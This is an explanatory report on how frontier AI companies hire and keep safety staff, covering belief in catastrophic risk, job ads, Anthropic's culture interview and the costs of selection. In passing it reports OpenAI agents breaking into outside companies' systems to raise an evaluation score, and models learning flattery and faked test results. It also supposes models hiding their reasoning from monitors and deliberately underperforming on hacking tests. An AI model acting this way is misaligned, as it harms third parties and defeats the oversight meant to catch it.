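# Belief, hiring and retention on safety teams at frontier AI companies

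## What safety teams do and what their members may believe

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Each has safety teams whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's own models. Some members took the job because they think advanced AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction, which people in the field call catastrophic risk. Others took it because the problems interest them, or because they want to stop chatbots from explaining how to make nerve gas. Anyone who staffs such a team has to decide whether to hire for belief in catastrophic risk, and resignations and dismissals since 2024 have drawn public attention to the question. The answer depends on what the work involves and on what "believing in AI risk" means, since the phrase covers at least five different claims.

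### Four kinds of work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and reinforcing the ones that score well, so the model can learn whatever earns a high score, including flattery and faking test results. An alignment researcher might train a small model to have a known flaw of this kind, check whether a proposed method finds or removes it, and then try the method on a large model. Results so far are partial. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no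 lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

Other staff test for dangerous capabilities. They give a model the tasks that someone building a weapon or breaking into a computer system would have to complete, along with the tools such a person would have, and compare its number of successes with a threshold the company set beforehand. The testing can itself be dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

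Safeguards staff work on the product that customers use, and much of their work resembles fraud prevention at a bank. They build filters that screen requests and answers, watch accounts for patterns of abuse, and decide how many honest users the company is willing to refuse in order to stop one dishonest user.

Safety teams also write reports and policy. A new model usually comes with a published report, often called a system card, on what the testers found. The company's safety framework, which underlies the report, is a policy that ties test results to precautions. The staff who draft these documents often also deal with governments and outside evaluators.

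Executives normally decide whether a model ships, while safety teams supply evidence and recommendations. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

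Company leaders also allocate compute, the processor time needed for experiments on AI models. Alignment researchers need it for nearly all their work, and they compete for it with the training of the next model and with paying customers. The aftermath of the July break-in suggests that company leaders make the large decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released.

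### Five propositions

Someone who professes to believe in AI risk may accept any or all of these:

1. Very capable AI, able to do most of what human experts do, is near.
2. Such a system could escape human control.
3. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is high.
4. Technical work can lower that chance.
5. Doing this work inside a frontier company is right.

The propositions depend on one another less than one might expect, as the first and third show. Short timelines do seem to increase the danger. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel's forecasts implied that a deadly AI catastrophe was five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this was because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill a tenth of the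 world's population, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. So two people can expect the same technology in the same year and still disagree widely about how dangerous it will be.

The second proposition has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that AI agents sometimes escape the environments their developers meant to keep them in, which nobody can reasonably deny after the incident in July 2026. The strong form is that a system could escape and stay out permanently, despite determined efforts to stop it. The July break-in is some evidence for the strong form, but a person can accept that it happened and still think defenders would win a longer contest.

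A person can also think catastrophe is likely without expecting people to lose control of AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts. In one, people lose control of AI, and in the other, they use it as a weapon, for example to make biological or chemical agents. An engineer who builds filters to block questions about pathogens may fear only the use of AI as a weapon and consider loss of control science fiction.

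The gap between the third and fourth propositions is easiest to see with numbers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to develop AI, treats an irreversible loss of human control as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*) that the loss has occurred. The study takes one probability, 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That probability corresponds to *H* = ln 4, or about 1.386.

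In an invented example, one researcher accepts the 75 percent figure but thinks a safety programme could remove only a hundredth of the hazard, which would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 74.65 percent. A colleague puts the probability at 5 percent but thinks the same programme could halve the hazard, which would lower it to about 2.5 percent. The colleague thinks catastrophe is far less likely, but has the better reason to join the team because they expect the programme to reduce the probability by roughly seven times as much.

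The fifth proposition is a judgement about conduct, so people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about it. The usual argument in favour is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among the first to do so. Nolan reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 described the staff there as acting on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. But a skilled employee may speed up the race he or she fears, and may give the company respectability it has not earned.

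A candidate may accept some of these propositions and reject others. Ruth, an invented example, has spent ten years breaking into banks' computer systems at the banks' request, and she is applying for a job testing models for hacking ability. She expects AI to be better at hacking than she is within two years. She accepts that agents can escape confinement but doubts that they could stay out, since the defenders will have AI too, and she puts the chance of a worldwide catastrophe below 1 percent. She is sure that testing helps, because she has watched banks fix the holes she found. She has no qualms about working for the company, because it has the newest models and outsiders see them late. Ruth therefore accepts the first, fourth and fifth propositions and the weak form of the second, and rejects the third. If an interviewer asks whether she believes in AI risk, her answer will depend on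 which proposition she thinks of first.

### Belief, understanding and conviction

A risk belief is a person's own estimate that catastrophic risk from AI is real and large enough to act on. Understanding is the ability to state and test the arguments for that risk, whether or not one accepts them. Ruth could understand the arguments well without sharing the belief. She might explain that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it achieves nothing while it is off, then name the assumptions in that argument and say which of them she thinks are false. Some people hold a risk belief with little understanding. They may have picked up an estimate of 20 percent from friends and be unable to say what would raise or lower it.

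Conviction is a risk belief strong enough to govern a person's choices about work, including choices that require sacrifice. Many people would give a pollster a worrying estimate of the risk but still take the best-paid job on offer, so they hold the belief without conviction. How people act on conviction depends on the fifth proposition. It leads one person to join a safety team for less than a product team would pay, and another to resign from the same team.

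An employer can assess a candidate's understanding more easily than their risk beliefs or conviction. A candidate can show understanding in an hour's conversation, for instance by giving the best case against their own view. For risk beliefs, the interviewer has only the candidate's word. Conviction shows mainly in past choices, so it is hard to assess in young candidates, who have made few.

### How common the beliefs are

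AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys. Its 2022 survey drew 738 responses from researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. People still cite that figure, but it predates most of the systems that cause worry today.

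For the next round, in October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2,778 who replied. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who received that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. A company that required applicants to put the chance at 10 percent or more would have turned away at least half of these researchers.

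Critics questioned who had responded to the survey and how carefully they had answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one researcher who ignored the invitation and guessed that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good reply to the complaint about the sample. The invitation did not mention risk, and only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median answer, 5 percent.

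So enthusiasts did not create the result. But the same evidence strengthens Dietterich's complaint, because it means many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. In the terms used above, the survey measured belief, much of it held with little understanding.

A differently worded question seems to produce the opposite finding. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts, which has some interest in the comparison, also points out that the London survey had a response rate of 4 percent,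 against 15 percent for the 2023 survey.

More recent work finds considerable alarm, though about less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 international experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. A severe cyberattack might meet that threshold without threatening human extinction, so these percentages don't show that fear of extinction has doubled from the 5 percent reported in 2023.

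AI researchers' opinion appears to have shifted towards slowing development. In the 2023 survey, about 35 percent wanted slower progress, about 35 percent wanted faster progress, and 27 percent were content with the current speed, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Three times as many wanted "much faster" progress as wanted "much slower" progress. Three years later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the questions and respondents were similar. Researchers may also want a slower pace because they worry about jobs or the concentration of power, so this preference is weak evidence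 for the third proposition.

All these surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom have never worked on a safety team. Evidence from inside the companies includes *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed it, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Pachocki signed, as did other senior people who build models, so the worry extends well beyond the safety teams. But the signatures don't show how many employees read the statement and declined to sign, and a person could sign it while thinking catastrophe unlikely.

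A few insiders have publicly estimated the chance that AI leads to human extinction. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. At least one safety lead at Anthropic has named a similar figure. These people chose to speak publicly, and their colleagues may think otherwise.

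### Safety teams by date

- July 2023 to May 2024: OpenAI's superalignment team, for research on controlling AI more capable than people.
- From October 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness team, for tests of dangerous capabilities.
- Until October 2024: OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, for advice on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI.
- September 2024 to February 2026: OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, for explaining and promoting the company's stated mission.
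- Active in February 2026: Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, for research on defences against misuse.
- Active in September 2026: Anthropic's alignment science group, under Evan Hubinger.
- Active in September 2026: Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, under Samuel Marks.

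## What AI companies ask of safety candidates

The Google DeepMind team that works on the most severe risks explicitly asks that recruits hold a certain belief about risk. Job ads at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly list skills and include a line or two about motive. Anthropic also gives every applicant, whatever the job, a culture interview about values and motives, separate from the technical tests. This interview has received more press attention than the other methods, but it is a poor way to learn what a candidate thinks about catastrophic risk.

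### Job advertisements

Rohin Shah leads DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person.) In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) list "mission alignment" first among the qualities they especially want. They write that people on the team are "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon", think it creates potentially existential risks, and feel a responsibility to act.

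This covers the first of the five propositions and a mild form of the third, since a risk can be potentially existential and still improbable. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent could apply in good conscience. Shah is fairly hopeful. In a podcast interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said he expected researchers to see problems coming and explained where he thinks "doomers" go wrong. So the team probably selects people who think the risk is worth working on, however likely they consider it.

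Google's formal advertisement for the same team, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), appeared in August. It describes the team's aim as reducing existential and catastrophic risk but lists only education and experience as qualifications. An applicant who read nothing else would not know that Shah's team cares about mission alignment. A posting that doesn't mention belief, whether from Google or another company, is therefore weak evidence that the team behind it ignores belief.

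Some other safety jobs at Google DeepMind look more purely technical. The company wanted candidates for its Gemini Safety team to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, plus significant work on post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. For a research job on models that handle more than text, it wanted "a strong awareness of the AI alignment and safety landscape", which a well-read sceptic could have.

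OpenAI's safety teams differ in how much prior interest in safety they expect. *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, open in June 2026, is a senior job devising demonstrations of how AI could go badly wrong, and the company wanted someone already "thinking about these problems night and day". Candidates for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, open in September, "don't need prior safety or alignment experience", and the company welcomes people who only recently realised that the field matters. It also courted newcomers for its superalignment team in 2023. The work itself may explain the difference. The agent safety team turns failures that have already happened into training material, so a good engineer can start from the records. The misalignment team tries to identify dangers long before they can do harm, which is easier for someone who has thought about them for years.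 *Researcher, Alignment Science* falls between the two, with a couple of lines about motive at the end of a long technical list.

Anthropic's early 2026 job ad, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, has only one requirement about motive, which is to "Care about the impacts of AI". The April 2024 version of *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* uses the same words. Almost any applicant could claim to meet this requirement, including one who wants AI to arrive sooner. For work against misuse, Anthropic also recruits for subject knowledge. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was looking for analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harm to stop its AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

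| Job | Words on motive or belief | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind (Farquhar and Shah) | "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon" | Fairly strong engineering, productive use of coding agents, comfort with uncertainty |
| The same team (Google) | None among the qualifications | Degree or equivalent, three years in software or machine learning, experience with research teams |
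| Misalignment Research (OpenAI) | "thinking about these problems night and day" | Four years in security research, attacks on AI systems or similar work, strong research record, clear communication |
| Agent Safety (OpenAI) | "motivated by agent safety" | Strength in research or machine-learning engineering, ability to run loosely defined projects alone |
| Alignment Science (OpenAI) | Care about "trustworthy, honest, and reliable" systems | Training and debugging large models, Python, mathematical rigour |
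| Alignment Science (Anthropic) | "Care about the impacts of AI" | Significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research, some familiarity with safety research |

Skill is also becoming harder to test. Farquhar and Shah let candidates use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, in every engineering interview, and expect most candidates who don't use them to fail. Felix Rieseberg, a manager at Anthropic, has dropped coding interviews because the company's model, Claude, does better at them than most applicants, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). If coding tests now separate candidates less well, companies will probably give more weight to judgement and motive, which are harder to assess.

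### Anthropic's culture interview

On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic calls its mission the "final arbiter in our decisions" and asks staff to keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in view. According to Fortune (2025), applicants in May 2025 also had to answer the question "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words.

Much of what outsiders know about the culture interview comes from Axios' *Scoop* of August 2026, which relied largely on unnamed applicants and former employees. Every candidate takes the interview. Pelaez's *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, a guide from a coaching company, adds that this holds at every level of seniority. The interviewer is an employee nominated by colleagues or managers. Meyer's *Mission as Management*, drawing on a profile in *Time*, reports that interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and training in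 several stages. A new employee could therefore be assessing candidates' motives within a couple of months of passing the interview.

The interviewer asks candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Some candidates also get a question about money. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up developing AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remember a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. The questions probably differ because, according to a former employee, Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them. Meyer gives a third version, in which the interviewer asks whether candidates would be willing to lose the value of their stock if the company withheld models because it could not guarantee their safety.

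Little is known about how interviewers judge the answers. Axios quotes a candidate who wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the candidate wrote. This is one anonymous candidate's impression, so it is weak evidence that the answer counted against them.

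People also disagree about when Anthropic began asking the stock question. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, and Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as "now" asking it. But posts on Blind indicate that candidates were already getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in a video from about 2024 that Anthropic had held a culture interview "since day one". These accounts can all be true if the question is newer than the interview and the two former employees left before it came into use or never heard it. Outlook Business retold the story as though the former employees had denied that the question is part of the process at all, a stronger claim than Axios reported.

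The question fits a worry that Axios attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to one unnamed source, he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. When Axios published its story, Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees and was aiming to go public at a $2 trillion valuation, as Fortune reported that month. In *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, Fore (2026) reports that the share sale had made hundreds of people millionaires by December. Fore also reports that Amodei wants new hires to care about more than money and asks them to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. He seems to want to pressure the rivals: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it." The practice also gives every recruit a reason to prepare a principled explanation, whatever their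 motives.

### What the stock question can and cannot detect

Descriptions of the culture interview tend to call everything it covers "values". An employer staffing a safety team needs to be more precise.

First, Anthropic uses the interview for the whole company, so an accountant may get the same question as an alignment researcher. Asking it widely makes sense, because sales staff, for example, might be tempted to resist a decision to hold back a profitable model. But a good answer is no evidence that someone can find the flaw in an alignment method. In the hypothetical, the company has already stopped for safety reasons. Members of a safety team have to work out whether such reasons exist, often while colleagues disagree, and a candidate can answer the question without showing that they can do that.

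The second is that being willing to accept a loss is different from believing the risk is high. Ruth, the invented bank-security expert who puts the chance of a worldwide catastrophe below 1 percent, might answer the stock question very well. She has savings, and she has seen enough careless firms to think that a company should not sell a product it can't vouch for. An alignment researcher with three children and a mortgage might put the chance at 30 percent and admit that losing the stock would make him miserable. An interviewer who treats the answers as a measure of risk belief will overestimate Ruth's and underestimate the researcher's.

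The wording also affects what the company learns. In the Axios version, candidates say how they would *feel*, and people can feel wretched about a decision they would support. The person on Blind said only that they would not be happy. In Meyer's version, candidates say what they would be *willing* to accept, which is closer to what the company needs to know. But even a sincere yes does not establish that a candidate holds any particular belief about risk, because they may accept this cost out of loyalty, indifference to money or general decency.

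In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026), who joined the company between October 2022 and May 2023, recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity (his ownership stake) and mentioning that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov was writing from memory and gives only the gist of the conversation. If a company holds people to such a pledge, a candidate who cares mainly about money has a strong reason to refuse, so the answer is more informative than a reply to a hypothetical question. But pledging is easier for people who are already rich or have nobody to support, and it measures generosity rather than belief. According to its careers page, Anthropic now has an optional scheme that matches employees' donations of equity, up to a quarter of their grant.

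### Coaching and rehearsed answers

Anyone who reads the stock question can guess which answer the company would like, and saying yes has no immediate downside for a candidate. Candidates also have strong financial reasons to prepare. Anthropic advertised its alignment science job at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, before equity. According to Axios, some applicants pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, who founded the preparation company Interviewing.io, defended the expense by saying it could raise a person's salary by $200,000. At that figure, $3,000 of coaching would, on average, pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of an offer by 1.5 percentage points.

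Interview coaches prepare candidates for questions about motive as well as technical ones. Exponent, which sells interview preparation, advises that a strong answer to "Why Anthropic?" shows "genuine interest in their safety-focused mission" and knowledge of how the company differs from competitors. It also warns against preparing only positive stories. A candidate who follows this advice will have rehearsed describing a failure, and an interviewer may mistake the rehearsed answer for candour.

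Coaching can make candidates' answers much less informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 candidates would accept the loss of their stock and say so. Of the other 60, a quarter bluff and the rest answer honestly. Then 55 people give the answer the company wants, and 73 percent of them mean it. If coaching raises the share of bluffers to three quarters, 85 people give that answer and only 47 percent of them mean it. That is barely better than the 40 percent the company would get by choosing at random. The 15 people who fail are the ones who told the truth against their own interests, a quality that a safety team might particularly want.

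Anthropic's interviewers can make bluffing harder by asking follow-up questions and varying what they ask. Pelaez describes candidates having to reason through ethical dilemmas and questions about AI safety, which takes more than a memorised line. Asking for a real moral quandary also helps, because the interviewer can press for details of what happened and who else was involved. But varying the questions also makes candidates harder to compare. If one candidate is asked about the stock going to zero and another gets a gentle question about revenue, any difference between their answers may come from the questions.

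Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages applicants to prepare for interviews with Claude, but asks them to use it to refine their ideas, not replace them. Anthropic also uses Claude to develop interview questions, so candidates can rehearse with the same family of models the company used to prepare the interview. Earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic wanted applicants to answer "Why Anthropic?" without AI help so that it could assess their own communication skills.

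DeepMind's safety team has tried to make preparation less useful. Farquhar and Shah ask applicants for a short paragraph on why they would suit the team and another on why they want to join, and warn that "real reasons get much better results for this than corporate waffle". Candidates who pass that stage have a short screening interview, designed so that practice would not help much. Only a fairly small number go on to about four longer interviews, and a very small number then meet particular teams. This should reduce the advantage of expensive coaching, but candidates can still invent blunt reasons as easily as polished ones.

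### Questions that test understanding

An interviewer can test whether a candidate understands the arguments about catastrophic risk by asking for the best case against the candidate's own view. People who hold the opposing view should be able to accept that case as fair. The interviewer can then ask which step of it is weakest and what evidence would change the candidate's mind.

Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth for the best case that an AI agent could escape its developers and stay out permanently. She might answer that the agent could copy itself to thousands of machines, and the defenders would have to find every copy. Banks take weeks to install a security fix because they have to check that it doesn't break anything else, and an agent could use those weeks to spread. She could then say she still expects the defenders to win because they will have AI at least as capable as the escaped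 agent. She would reconsider if the defenders failed to clear the network in a realistic exercise where both sides had the same model. The interviewer would learn a good deal about how she reasons from this answer. A weaker candidate might dismiss escape as science fiction, or agree that it is a terrible danger but be unable to describe how it would happen.

Farquhar and Shah's post suggests several more topics, because they treat many disagreements about safety as factual. One is whether a "software-only intelligence explosion" is plausible, meaning that AI could improve its own software at an ever-increasing rate without more chips. A candidate who thinks it is plausible should be able to explain that it might stall because experiments need compute, and a million automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. A candidate who doubts it should be able to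 argue that better software gets more out of each chip, so every improvement reduces the compute needed for the next experiment.

Another topic is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If developers penalise reasoning that looks suspicious, the model may learn to hide it while behaving just as badly. DeepMind's team studied when this kind of training is risky. An interviewer could ask the candidate to name a condition that would make it safe, and then to design an experiment that could prove them wrong.

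Companies should also ask candidates who are enthusiastic about a team's approach to argue against it. Farquhar and Shah, for example, concede that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to some useful work on present ones, so they could ask an admirer to argue that their team has its priorities wrong.

Candidates will rehearse for these questions too, but this does less harm than practising how to sound sincere. To prepare the best arguments on both sides of several disputes well enough to survive follow-up questions, they have to learn the arguments, which is what the employer wanted. The interviewer can therefore publish the topics in advance and ask every candidate the same opening question, which makes the answers easier to compare. Two interviewers could score the answers separately, against criteria written beforehand.

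This kind of interview favours people who talk well and may underrate a careful researcher who thinks slowly or is working in a second language. Letting candidates write their answer first would help. The interviewers also need to understand the arguments, or they will reward fluency. A candidate may explain both sides very well without caring much which is true, so an employer who also wants conviction will have to assess it separately.

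## Whether to hire for conviction or for skill

An interviewer can learn in an hour whether a candidate understands the arguments about catastrophic risk. Employers find it harder to decide whether to require conviction too, and turn away skilled people who lack it. The answer depends on how much of the work a manager can check and how many good applicants the company would lose by requiring it.

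### The case for conviction

Suppose a company hopes to release a new model on Tuesday, and a manager asks a researcher to find out whether it behaves worse when nobody seems to be watching. The researcher tries 200 situations, finds nothing wrong and writes a report. The manager can't tell from the report whether the model behaves well or the researcher gave up too early. A researcher who thinks the answer could bear on human survival has a strong reason to spend the weekend inventing harder tests. He also has a reason to report a bad result, even if delaying the release lowers the value of his own shares.

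Safety teams leave a good deal to people's own judgement. In MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman reports on 23 interviews that MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they wanted recruits who could set their own direction. Teichman says that perhaps the most essential and elusive skill is "research taste", the ability to spot promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance.

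Several people who hire or train safety researchers want conviction. Farquhar and Shah look for recruits to DeepMind's safety team who feel a responsibility to act on the risk. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's employees have faith that "everyone else there is working for the right reason", so they presumably have less need to check up on one another. Within MATS, Chris Ackerman has written a memo urging the programme to filter more aggressively for mission alignment, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*.

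Pay is another reason for small organisations to hire for conviction. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted people who "care deeply about AI risk", partly because employers with fewer than 50 staff can't match the salaries at big technology companies. Frontier companies pay enough to attract people who would take any job with the same salary, so they have more reason to ask candidates about their motives but can trust the answers less.

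But the researcher who works through the weekend may do so out of professional pride. Ruth, the hypothetical bank-security expert who thinks a worldwide catastrophe is very unlikely, has often told banks about security flaws they didn't want to hear about. An accountant can also refuse to sign false accounts without fearing a catastrophe.

Conviction can also make people less candid. Someone who joined a frontier company to keep a less careful rival from taking the lead may see a delayed release as dangerous, and play down a doubtful test result in the belief that this protects human survival. An employer who wants to hear bad news should therefore look for candidates who have delivered it before. Former colleagues can often say whether a candidate has done so, but few know what the candidate privately thinks about extinction. Teichman's interviewees already rely mainly on people who have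 worked with the candidate, and learn more from them than from credentials, interviews or publications.

### The case for skill

In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety for MATS. They report in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* that safety teams at frontier companies most wanted experienced "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. The teams had long backlogs of experiments, and nearly every job required excellent software skills because the codebases were so large that many developers would struggle with them. The teams had less use for "Connectors", who develop new theories and lines of research.

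Employers still preferred Iterators in the 2025 interviews. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experiments. They also reported that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because juniors tended to accept badly designed code. So automation may increase the value of both engineering judgement and good ideas about what to study.

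The results of much of this work don't depend on what the engineer believes about the future of AI. Suppose an engineer improves a filter so that it misses 1 dangerous request in 100 instead of 5, without refusing honest users more often. Colleagues can rerun the test and get the same numbers whether or not the engineer expects human extinction. The argument for hiring for conviction is weak here because the manager can check the work.

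Frontier companies already staff some safety work on the basis of skill. MATS distinguishes research roles at these companies from implementation roles, in which engineers build safety measures into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill implementation roles largely with their existing engineers, who know the systems. Many of those engineers presumably joined to build products, so their employers seem willing to give them safety work without selecting them for their beliefs about AI risk.

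Other surveys also find shortages of particular skills. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes 2025) reports that they had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. These employers may still think conviction is important but get plenty of applicants who have it.

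Some people in the field think extra technical skill adds little once a researcher has enough. Commenters argued about this under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by Ryan Kidd of MATS. Kidd was confident that MATS had become better at finding and training machine-learning researchers, mostly Iterators. One critic who replied didn't "care much for ML skill at the margin" and found mentors' ratings more interesting.

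### Requiring understanding and leaving belief open

A company can take a middle course by requiring applicants to understand the arguments for catastrophic risk but not to accept them. Understanding the arguments helps a tester choose what to look for. For example, a model might deliberately fail a test of its hacking ability if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions. Ruth can check for this even though she thinks it unlikely, while a frightened colleague who has never heard of the problem will probably miss it.

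Employees can also learn about the field shortly before they start the job or once they are in it. Several of the people Barnes surveyed said that a fellowship or a course from BlueDot, a training organisation, could give talented people enough background for jobs outside technical AI research. BlueDot's introductory course takes 30 hours. A company that finds a superb security engineer with no knowledge of the field can therefore teach her about it, though it would be wrong to try to make her afraid of AI.

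Employers shouldn't assume that a candidate with a CV full of safety programmes understands the case for AI risk. In the discussion under Kidd's post, someone claimed that by the end of a MATS programme half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk". This is one person's impression, but an interviewer could easily ask a candidate to explain the risk.

One objection to a middle course between hiring for conviction and hiring for skill is that someone may understand the danger perfectly and not care. Such a person might do excellent work while a manager was checking it and the minimum at other times. Employers would therefore need to test for conscientiousness, and references or a trial period would do this better than questions about extinction. Some employers told Teichman they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five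 times as many people.

### What a belief filter costs

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 10 jobs, and their scores on a skill test follow a bell curve. If the company hires the 10 highest scorers, they average about 2.67 standard deviations above the applicant mean. Now suppose the company first rejects everyone without a risk belief, and that this belief is unrelated to skill. If 200 people pass, the best 10 of them average about 2.06 standard deviations above the applicant mean. If 500 pass, the best 10 average about 2.42.

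These figures come from the formula *φ*(*z*)/*p*, which gives the average score of the top fraction *p* of a bell curve. *z* is the score that only this fraction exceeds, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve at that point. If a company hires 10 people from 1,000, *p* is 0.01, *z* is about 2.33 and *φ*(*z*) is about 0.0267. If it hires 10 from 200, *p* rises to 0.05, so it has to accept lower scores.

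The stricter filter lowers measured skill by 0.60 standard deviations, but it lowers actual performance by less because no test predicts performance perfectly. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.42, someone who scores 1 standard deviation above average will typically perform 0.42 standard deviations above average. A 0.60 drop in measured skill would then mean a drop of about 0.25 standard deviations in performance.

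That correlation is realistic for a good interview. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates it for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets much the same questions and interviewers score the answers consistently. No other method in the comparison predicted performance better. Work samples reached 0.33, unstructured interviews 0.19 and years of job experience 0.07. The correlation for structured interviews also varies a good deal between workplaces, and would be below 0.18 in roughly one in ten.

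| Applicants who pass the belief filter | Average test score of the 10 hired | Expected performance with a structured interview (0.42) | Expected performance with an unstructured interview (0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2.67 | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 2.42 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 2.06 | 0.87 | 0.39 |

A company that interviews badly loses little by filtering for belief, since it isn't choosing very skilled people anyway. It would gain far more by improving the interview. With no belief filter, moving from unstructured to structured interviews raises expected performance by 0.61, more than twice as much as the strict filter lowers it.

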